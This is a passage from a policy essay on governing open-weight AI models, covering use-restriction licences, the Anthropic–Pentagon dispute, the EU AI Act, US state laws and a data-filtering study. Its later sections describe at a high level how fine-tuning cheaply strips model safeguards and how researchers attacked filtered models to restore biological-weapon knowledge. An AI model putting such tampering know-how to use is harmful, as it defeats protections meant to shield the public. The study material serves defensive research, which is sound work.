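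Removing a model from a host makes it harder to find and less convenient to use. Many programs fetch models from Hugging Face automatically and stop working when the page disappears. This may be enough to put off a curious teenager, and it can slow the spread of a model in the first hours after a leak. The small fraud business would need perhaps an afternoon to work around the removal, or it could download DeepSeek V4-Flash instead.

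Many copies of restricted models no longer carry their licence. A developer might get more out of repositories by asking them to restore the terms to the page instead of removing the weights. Someone writing scam letters would ignore the terms, but a company's lawyers would read them.

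## Who does obey the terms, and at what cost

Corporate lawyers are central to the case for use restrictions. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024), the published version of the study that sorted 77 licence clauses, argues that these restrictions deter "even without aggressive enforcement". Corporations employ legal teams to make sure they comply with the agreements they adopt, including restrictions in open-source software.

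They also think a licence can do things that a statute can't. Legislation is the better tool in the long run, but a licence can fill the gap until legislators catch up, and the developer knows its model's weaknesses. For example, a translation model that gets many words wrong is harmless for reading a holiday menu but dangerous for translating a medical record. The developer can write that limit into the model's licence, which is easier than having a legislature write a rule for each such model.

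Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, argues that programmers respect the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, partly because it represents a bargain they all understand, in which people who build on shared work share their own. He expects use restrictions passed from user to user to become a similar custom. Everyone who passes a model on could enforce them, but "enforcement is not a duty". He doesn't claim that the licences give anyone full control over a model, just as Contractor and colleagues never claimed that a licence would work by itself.

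The claim about legal teams is plausible, but McDuff and colleagues didn't test it. They interviewed four people, all of whom had chosen such a licence for their own project, and didn't ask anyone what complying with one was like. The complaints from business users are better evidence, because a firm that planned to ignore the terms would have little reason to object to them.

### How much harm is within reach

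A rule that binds only law-abiding users is still worth having if those users do enough harm. The defenders' case therefore depends on premise 4, that the most serious harms come from actors who ignore the law.

The licences themselves suggest that their drafters had lawful users in mind at least as often as criminals. By a rough count, half of the 22 types of clause that McDuff and colleagues identified cover things a respectable company or public agency might do. Examples are giving medical advice with an unaccredited system, predicting who will commit a crime, and leaving a binding decision entirely to a machine. Such uses can do a lot of damage in total. If a hiring model wrongly rejected one applicant in a hundred and handled two million applications a year, 20,000 people would lose a fair chance at a job without anyone meaning them harm. (The numbers are invented.)

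Some harm from users within the law's reach still falls outside the clauses. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, note that the consultancy Deloitte has repeatedly delivered work containing references made up by an AI. BLOOM's clause on false information requires an intention to harm others, so it wouldn't cover carelessness.

They also describe how users of Grok, xAI's hosted model, made at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children in the weeks after 25 December 2025. Many of them were presumably not sophisticated threat actors, and xAI could have closed their accounts. Its terms prohibited sexual images of children but had no specific clause on sexual images of adults made without consent. Users kept making the images after xAI had promised suspensions, so the ability to close accounts is of little value if the company doesn't use it.

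Nobody has measured what share of the harm from AI comes from people whom licence terms could influence. Premise 4 is probably right about the worst imaginable single event, such as a biological attack, but it is unproven for total harm.

### What the 2025 study measured

The fullest data on these licences come from *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 of them had a licence. Licences with use restrictions accounted for 12.1 per cent and ordinary open-source licences for 61.5 per cent.

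McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, and the number of models using these licences did rise, from 41,700 in January 2024 to about 79,000 (12.1 per cent of 650,000). But their share of all models counted fell by half, from 24 per cent to 12.1 per cent, even though the later study seems to count more kinds of licence.

They also studied an online tool that lets developers assemble their own licence from 25 clauses, ten of them compulsory. People generated 308 licences with it in 14 months. The most popular type allowed research use only. Nearly half of the licences restricted source code, which few earlier licences of this kind had done. Users rarely chose the clauses on warfare and bodily harm, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine how a text generator could lead to someone's death.

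None of this shows whether anybody obeys the terms. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Software can scan a product's code for a restricted model, but it can't tell whether a customer is using the product to screen asylum seekers. The researchers suggest a public forum for complaints, along with fingerprints in models and watermarks in their output. The fingerprints and watermarks would help to show which model someone had used, but a person would still have to judge whether the use was forbidden.

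The study also fits poorly with the claim that the terms deter without aggressive enforcement. A year later, largely the same group wrote that tracking was urgently needed and that violations might increase without it.

### When the user is a government

Armed forces in a democracy obey laws and employ lawyers, yet they can do more harm than almost any criminal. They also have enough bargaining power to get the terms changed.

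In November 2024, Meta exempted American defence users from Llama's ban on military use. Meta mentioned in its announcement that Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. The ban had applied equally to this work and to choosing targets, which is a reason to write narrower terms. After the exemption, the ban applied mainly to foreign armed forces, including one whose researchers had already used Llama despite the ban.

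Anthropic refused to make a similar change. Its Claude models are closed, but its terms for the Pentagon worked much like an open-weight licence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

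In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

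Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the Californian court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the procurement law Hegseth had used. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon excluded the company over its "refusal to assent to a contract term" rather than its views on regulation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

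The exclusion remains in place. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

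By then the Pentagon had changed suppliers. It had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but the work took about two months longer because so many systems contained it, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that relays the BBC. Meanwhile, the Pentagon did more work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The technology chief of Palantir, a contractor whose software had included Claude, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

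The Pentagon spent months trying to have the two clauses removed, when it could have kept them and broken them in secret. This is good evidence that terms matter to lawful users. It also counts against Stallman's expectation that a state would ignore a licence it disliked.

Besides the contract, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would build its limits into later versions of Claude, and the appeals court agreed that the military can't rely on models that never change. A developer of open weights has less of this leverage, because the user can keep the old version indefinitely and fine-tune it.

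The terms stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for the two purposes, but they can't stop it from using another company's model. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer over the terms, and told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few developers could afford to lose that much by insisting on their terms.

### What the terms cost honest users

A hospital with a useful but borderline project has as much to lose from a lawsuit as the listed company in the deterrence example, so a vague licence term may deter both.

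Researchers already have this problem. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of five hosted services in November 2025. OpenAI prohibited national security or intelligence work without its approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic prohibited most systems that infer people's emotions, a common subject in social science. Bans on bypassing a model's safeguards can also cover *red-teaming*, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

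Their study covers hosted services, where the company can close a researcher's account. Someone who tests an open-weight model on a private machine is less likely to be noticed. But Llama 4's policy, for example, forbids removing the model's safety measures, and researchers remove those measures to find out how well they hold. A university's lawyers may still object to a clause like this.

Small firms have trouble both issuing licences and complying with them. One founder told McDuff and colleagues that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the firm didn't have. Another interviewee thought anyone would find it hard to tell licence A from licence B. A firm that combines several models may have to follow the strictest terms of each, and some copyleft licences don't allow added use restrictions. Restrictions on data can cause similar problems. The Allen Institute for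 AI first released its Dolma training data under a licence with use restrictions. It later switched to an open licence, which let it publish the models trained on that data under Apache 2.0.

Defenders of the licences, such as McDuff and colleagues, want to standardise them. Developers would choose clauses from a common list, as the group's online tool already allows, and software would check whether the licences in a project are compatible. Lawyers would then not have to read a new text for every model. A court ruling or a clear statement from the developer would still be needed to settle what a clause means in a borderline case.

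The Free Software Foundation objects to RAILs however well they are drafted, and in April 2026 it called them "nonfree and unethical". In the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, its main complaints are that RAILs don't require developers to supply what users need to control their own computing, such as the training data, settings and source code, and that they deny people a program they might have used for the common good. The Foundation would rather fight injustice with strong copyleft licences and public support for free software.

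The first complaint is true, but MIT and Apache 2.0 don't require any of those things either. It is more convincing as a complaint about marketing, because a developer can call a model responsible while keeping its training secret. The second complaint applies only to use restrictions. Defenders of these restrictions reply that some developers wouldn't release their models without them, and that a restricted model gives users more freedom than a withheld one. That was a good answer in 2022, but it is weaker now that OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models under Apache 2.0. It still holds for a developer who won't release a model without conditions.

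### When the law relies on a licence

California requires some AI companies to include a particular term in their licences. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose systems generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden label in the output that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. A company that licenses its system to someone else must require by contract that the licensee preserve the system's ability to add the label. If the company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

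The legislature amended the Act in October 2025, moving its starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment also bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly making available a system that doesn't add the labels.

A developer who gives a model away has little reason to sue over a broken licence, but the Act lets the state's Attorney General and local government lawyers seek an injunction against a licensee who keeps using the model after losing the licence. They can also seek $5,000 a day from a developer that doesn't meet its own obligations. This should work on a company that builds a photo app on a licensed model, because officials could find the company and see from its customers' pictures that the labels were gone.

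The licence term works less well on downloaded weights. The 96 hours start only when the developer finds out, and the Act doesn't require developers to look. Someone like B, who picked up a copy that had lost its terms, may not be a licensee at all, and ending a licence won't affect a person making fake videos abroad. The rules don't cover text or systems with fewer users than the threshold, and it is unclear how a developer would count the monthly users of a file that people run at home. The Act is also hard to reconcile with Apache 2.0, which grants permission irrevocably and doesn't require anyone to preserve a label. The duty on download sites may achieve more than the licence term because it doesn't depend on what the uploader agreed to.

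Henderson and Lemley warned about untested terms, but a broader danger is that officials will count a licence as a safeguard and leave out a stronger one. According to McDuff and colleagues, PEReN, a French government office that advises on digital regulation, prefers open models with a licence that "does not allow unethical usage". An agency that picks a model this way may behave better itself, but fraudsters can download the same model.

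Mitchell had a related doubt about BigScience's general licence. Gaps in its wording made him wonder whether it was meant to take action against unethical uses or mainly to express concern about them.

Defenders can fairly reply that they never promised such protection. BigScience warns in its licence that the restrictions might not be enough, and McDuff and colleagues themselves publicised the lack of tracking. But those warnings are in research papers and legal preambles, and an official comparing models may see only which ones have a responsible licence.

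## Laws on releasing and possessing model weights

A law on release applies to what the developer does, before the model has any users, while use restrictions and criminal statutes depend on what a user does with the model. To enforce a release law, officials need to identify who is publishing the weights, which is usually easy, and assess how much harm the model could do, which is harder. They don't need to find someone who used the model to write scam letters or prove what that person intended.

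### Gatekeepers and safety rules

Legal scholars gave reasons for shifting duties from wrongdoers to other people long before anyone released a language model. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for wrongs they could have prevented but neither committed nor mainly benefited from. These gatekeepers include the accountants and lawyers of a company that defrauds investors. Kraakman (1998) explains in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that a gatekeeper's main power is to withhold something the wrongdoer needs. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can stop a fraudulent share offering even if the client isn't afraid of prison.

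The strategy works better if the gatekeeper has money to lose and the expertise to recognise trouble. When the wrongdoing is deliberate, Kraakman thinks success depends largely on how easily the wrongdoer can avoid an honest gatekeeper, for example by finding a dishonest accountant.

An AI developer has the expertise, and often the money, to act as a gatekeeper. But a developer that publishes weights never meets its users, so it can't turn away suspicious ones as an accountant can with clients. It can refuse a ransomware gang only by refusing everyone, and the gang may still find a comparable model elsewhere.

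*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) objects more generally that gatekeeper liability is justified only if it deters wrongdoing more efficiently than the alternatives, which is hard to show when the law can already punish the individuals and companies responsible. This is a good objection for corporate misconduct, but a weaker one for ransomware gangs, which authorities seldom manage to punish.

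Kraakman's argument gives a reason why the duty might fall on the developer, but leaves open whether the law should set safety rules in advance or let victims sue afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches. The threat of a lawsuit works badly when the harm could exceed what the responsible party can pay, or when that party might never be sued.

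In the basic model of Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, a party that must pay for all the harm it causes chooses its spending on safety, *x*, to make this total as small as possible:

*x* + *r*(*x*) × *h*

Here *h* is the size of the harm and *r*(*x*) is the probability that it happens, which falls as spending on safety rises. Suppose releasing a model could lead to $10 billion of harm, and $50 million of testing would reduce the probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would do the testing.

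A developer with only $2 billion can't lose more than that. For this developer the testing saves 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it saves money by skipping the tests. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. A richer developer would skip them too if victims could trace the harm to its model only one time in four, because the testing would then save it $25 million. Courts could correct for this by awarding four times the harm, but then the developer would need $40 billion. (The figures are invented.)

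A rule that requires the testing avoids both problems, since nobody has to trace the harm or collect $10 billion afterwards. But Shavell notes that regulation, unlike lawsuits, costs money even when nothing has gone wrong. Regulators may also know less about a risk than the people who create it. For that reason Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining regulation with liability is generally best.

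The case for safety rules applies well to open-weight models. A biological attack could do far more damage than any developer could pay for, and investigators might never learn which model the attackers had used. But the regulator's lack of knowledge is a problem, because a developer knows its own model better than any official does, and neither can predict what thousands of strangers will do with the weights after fine-tuning them.

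### What a release law can require

The simplest requirement is that developers test a model before release to see whether it has passed a *capability threshold*, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. The law or the developer's own policy determines what happens if it has.

An approval rule goes further by requiring an official's consent before release. A legislature could also require staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually so that problems appear while few people have the model. Staging works only until the weights are public. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, describes one version in which vetted researchers get the weights but the public doesn't.

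Other rules apply after release. Developers may have to report serious incidents, and although a report can't undo a release, it may influence the next one. Export controls, which governments have long applied to weapons and advanced machinery, cover transfers of the weights to other countries.

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged a possibly high risk that its closed model Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test whether it was. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with more openness for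 models whose developers have shown them to be safe.

### The EU's rules for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of these laws now in force. It sets duties for *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks, and further duties for those with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The provider must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). These duties still apply if the provider publishes the weights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of open-source models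 with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice:

- Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before they release it, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.
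- They go through the risk assessment again before a significant update, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.
- They may choose staged access as one way to reduce risk, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

Signatories also promise not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but they largely define "unacceptable" themselves. Meta, then the best-known Western developer of open-weight models, refused to sign in 2025, though it still has to obey the Act.

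The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *Article 93* (European Commission) allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

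A developer with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of €300 million. If it expected to gain €100 million by publishing weights that the Commission wanted withheld, the fine would deter it if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was at least one in three.

The Commission could stop an open release, but it would have to act quickly, because developers don't need its approval to publish and a recall after publication removes only the official copy. Its best opportunity is between receiving the risk report and the release. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

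The rules for providers mostly do not apply to people who modify a model after its release. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat someone who fine-tunes a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the fine-tuning must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on ten million word fragments takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than a millionth of that threshold, and can be enough to remove the model's safeguards. Only the original developer therefore has a duty to anticipate such changes.

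### Do use restrictions cost a developer the open-source exemption?

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model, and it exempts foreign providers from appointing a representative in the EU. Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* adds that none of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk.

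To qualify, a model needs a licence that lets everyone use, change and share it. One paragraph of the European Commission's guidelines says the licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under similar conditions. This seems to rule out a RAIL, but a later paragraph allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate to that risk and must not unfairly single out particular users.

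A narrow licence ban on building biological weapons would probably satisfy the guidelines. BLOOM's ban on breaking any applicable law might not, because it covers trivial offences as well as serious ones. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could decide differently.

Commercial terms conflict more clearly with the exemption, because the guidelines disqualify licences that allow only research or require large companies to obtain a separate licence. Llama 2's threshold of 700 million monthly users would fail for that reason, and Kimi K3's revenue clause probably would too. A developer can therefore keep the exemption if it forbids dangerous uses, but not if it charges its biggest users. The most powerful models don't get the exemption under any licence.

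Under the guidelines, licence terms can also determine who counts as a model's provider. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may distribute and use its model, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider and takes on the legal duties. This works because the firm sells openly in Europe, and the exclusion would make no difference to a fraudster in Lisbon.

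### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

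California law doesn't require developers to get a model approved, but it does require them to follow their own frameworks. If a developer published weights above a capability level it had promised not to exceed, the state could fine it up to $1 million. That would probably not deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million. The developer could also avoid the fine by revising its framework first, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

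New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade site The Paypers, the act sets the same revenue threshold, requires a published safety framework, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger, because it would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the resulting amendments removed the ban.

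Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits address the problem that developers know more about their models than regulators do. But like the other two laws, SB 315 lets developers decide whether to publish weights.

### How federal policy changed

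The federal government considered going further in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, invited comments in February 2024, received 332 and published its report in July.

The report considered three broad approaches: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, or accepting and promoting openness. One option was for the government to review the licences that developers attach to their models. Such a review could have made the licences clearer, but NTIA itself observed that limits on use "can be hard to enforce".

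NTIA recommended monitoring. It concluded that the evidence at the time could not show that restrictions were justified, but also could not rule out that they might be in the future. It wanted to judge open-weight models by their *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and other technology. It also said open-weight models had benefits, such as letting hospitals and banks use AI without sending data to anyone else and spreading control of the technology beyond a few large companies.

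The plan was for the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and restrict access or take other measures if the risk had grown. Part of the evidence would come from measuring how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. If an ability appears in closed models first, officials can study it before anyone can download a model that has it.

That warning period has become shorter. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public closed models. NTIA had warned that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. Three months leaves very little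 time to test a new ability, agree on a rule and bring it into force.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its first export rule covering model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to many foreign destinations. The rule exempted published weights because officials judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks.

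Under the rule, a company might have needed permission to copy a model to its own data centre abroad, but not to post the same model publicly on Hugging Face. This exemption makes some sense if the aim is to prevent rivals from acquiring secrets, because published weights aren't secret, but it meant the rule could not have prevented an open release. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

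Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and says that the decision to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer". No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which puts even the reporting duties that states impose on developers at some risk.

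| Rule | Before release | After release | Could it stop an open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce risks, notify the Commission | Report serious incidents; the Commission may seek restriction or recall | Yes, if the Commission acts before people download the weights |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 15 days | No, though breaking one's own framework can bring a fine |
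| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No approval needed | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Licence to export the weights of some closed models | None for published weights | No |

### Banning the tool itself

All the rules in the table apply to developers, but Britain has made it an offence for anyone to possess a model made for generating child sexual abuse imagery.

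The government included the offence in its Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025. The bill criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Internet Watch Foundation still described the offence as a proposal in its 2026 report on imagery from 2025.

Possessing the images is already illegal, but the offence covers someone who has a custom model and no images, perhaps because he deleted them. Police who find the model on his computer could charge him without proving that he had used it. They could also charge the people who build and trade such models on dark web forums. Seizing a suspect's computer would remove his copy of the weights, which a developer would struggle to do even after winning a lawsuit over a licence.

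Police still have to find him first, and premise 2 applies to this offence too, because he already risks prison for the images.

The offence covers models that someone made or adapted to produce abuse images, not ordinary image generators that people could misuse. Stable Diffusion as its developers released it would therefore be legal, but a version fine-tuned on abuse images would not. Nearly everyone can obey such a law without giving up anything they need, because a model built to produce abuse images has almost no legitimate users. The exception is safety testers, who may need to find out whether a model can make these images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let authorised organisations run such tests.

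Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to produce such images and also systems that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. The developer of a general image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't intend the system to produce them.

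But the ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That list doesn't include possession alone. The AI Act also treats a model as a component of a system, so someone who publishes only a model's weights might argue that the ban doesn't apply. EDRi, a European digital rights network, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and did nothing about companies that export systems prohibited within the EU.

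### Research and competition

The most common objection to restricting weights is that law-abiding people lose too much. According to *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), open weights let small firms and universities build on a model that was very expensive to train, without depending on the developer's prices or permission. They also let outside researchers look for flaws and publish what they find, whereas users of a closed model mostly have to trust the company.

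They also think enthusiasts exaggerate these benefits. Programmers can develop open-source software in new directions, as Apple did when it built its operating systems partly on free code. With weights alone, they can fine-tune a model but not rebuild it, because the developer usually keeps the training data private. In their view, even a brilliant engineer outside Meta couldn't have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. Open weights help researchers, but they also let a determined person remove a model's safeguards for less than $200.

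Defenders of release laws reply that the thresholds exempt almost all models. A university project uses far fewer than 10²⁵ calculations, and a developer could give vetted researchers access to a model that it withholds from the public. But if a company chooses the researchers, it might prefer those who are unlikely to embarrass it. An approval process that Google could easily afford could also be too expensive for a new competitor, so the argument about cost is much stronger against a requirement for advance approval than against a duty to test and report.

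### Free speech

In the United States, a developer could also argue that publishing weights is speech. Courts have considered a similar argument about encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export it, which included posting it on the internet. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the requirement was a *prior restraint*, a demand for official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code.

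However, courts have allowed limits on what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted the program's function.

Weights have a weaker claim to protection as expression than any of these programs, which people wrote and could use to explain an idea to another programmer. The features that make weights hard to copyright also make them hard to defend as expression, so a developer who loses on copyright may well lose on expression too.

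A law based on dangerous capabilities would therefore have a fair chance in court, and a better one than a general system of advance approval. Even reporting requirements could be blocked. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and disinformation, because it probably compelled them to speak about controversial subjects. A requirement to report whether a model can help with a cyberattack is easier to defend because the information is more factual.

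### Models below the thresholds

The models in the best-documented cases of misuse were far too small for any of these laws to cover. Meta trained the 13-billion-weight LLaMA behind ChatBIT on about a trillion word fragments, which took roughly 8 × 10²² calculations. That is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thousandth of California's. It is also below the 10²³ calculations that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were also well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

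Supporters can answer that the thresholds are meant to prevent catastrophes, which small models are less likely to cause. The Commission may also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its abilities justify it. But computation is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to produce better models with less computation.

Lowering the thresholds enough to include LLaMA-13B would also bring in many university and hobby projects, whose developers can't afford elaborate tests and have no revenue to fine. The British offence avoids this problem by defining the forbidden model by its purpose, whatever its size. That works for abuse imagery because offenders fine-tune models specifically to produce it. It wouldn't work for scam letters, because any model that writes well can write them.

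## Limiting what models can do and who can use them

Making a biological weapon, unlike writing a scam letter, takes specialised knowledge that few users will ask for, so a developer could try to build a model that lacks that knowledge. If that worked, even a user who ignored the licence couldn't get it from the model. A developer that keeps the weights private can also control who uses the model and what they get from it.

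### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion word fragments. They trained one model on all the data, and for the others they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

A program flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms such as "pathogen". The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, a little over 8 per cent of the main training set. In the last stage of training, a milder version passed flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

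The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model can score 46 per cent on the standard test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

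The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million word fragments of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted all 10,000. Ordinary fine-tuning for harmless purposes didn't restore the knowledge either.

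Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If such a chip rents for $3 an hour, each attack cost roughly $100. An amateur might give up after spending that much, but the ransomware gang in the deterrence example could easily afford it. Nobody knows what $100,000 would have achieved.

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models a summary of a relevant paper, because the models could then answer questions about it. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the documents can also read them without a model. That is reassuring about simple facts, but less so about papers that an amateur couldn't understand alone. The researchers also tried teaching the models false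 biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material.

These were small models, and their makers didn't train them to compete with commercial ones. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, to its general skill at programming and reasoning. A developer could hardly filter out that skill and still sell the model to programmers.

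### Training a model to resist tampering

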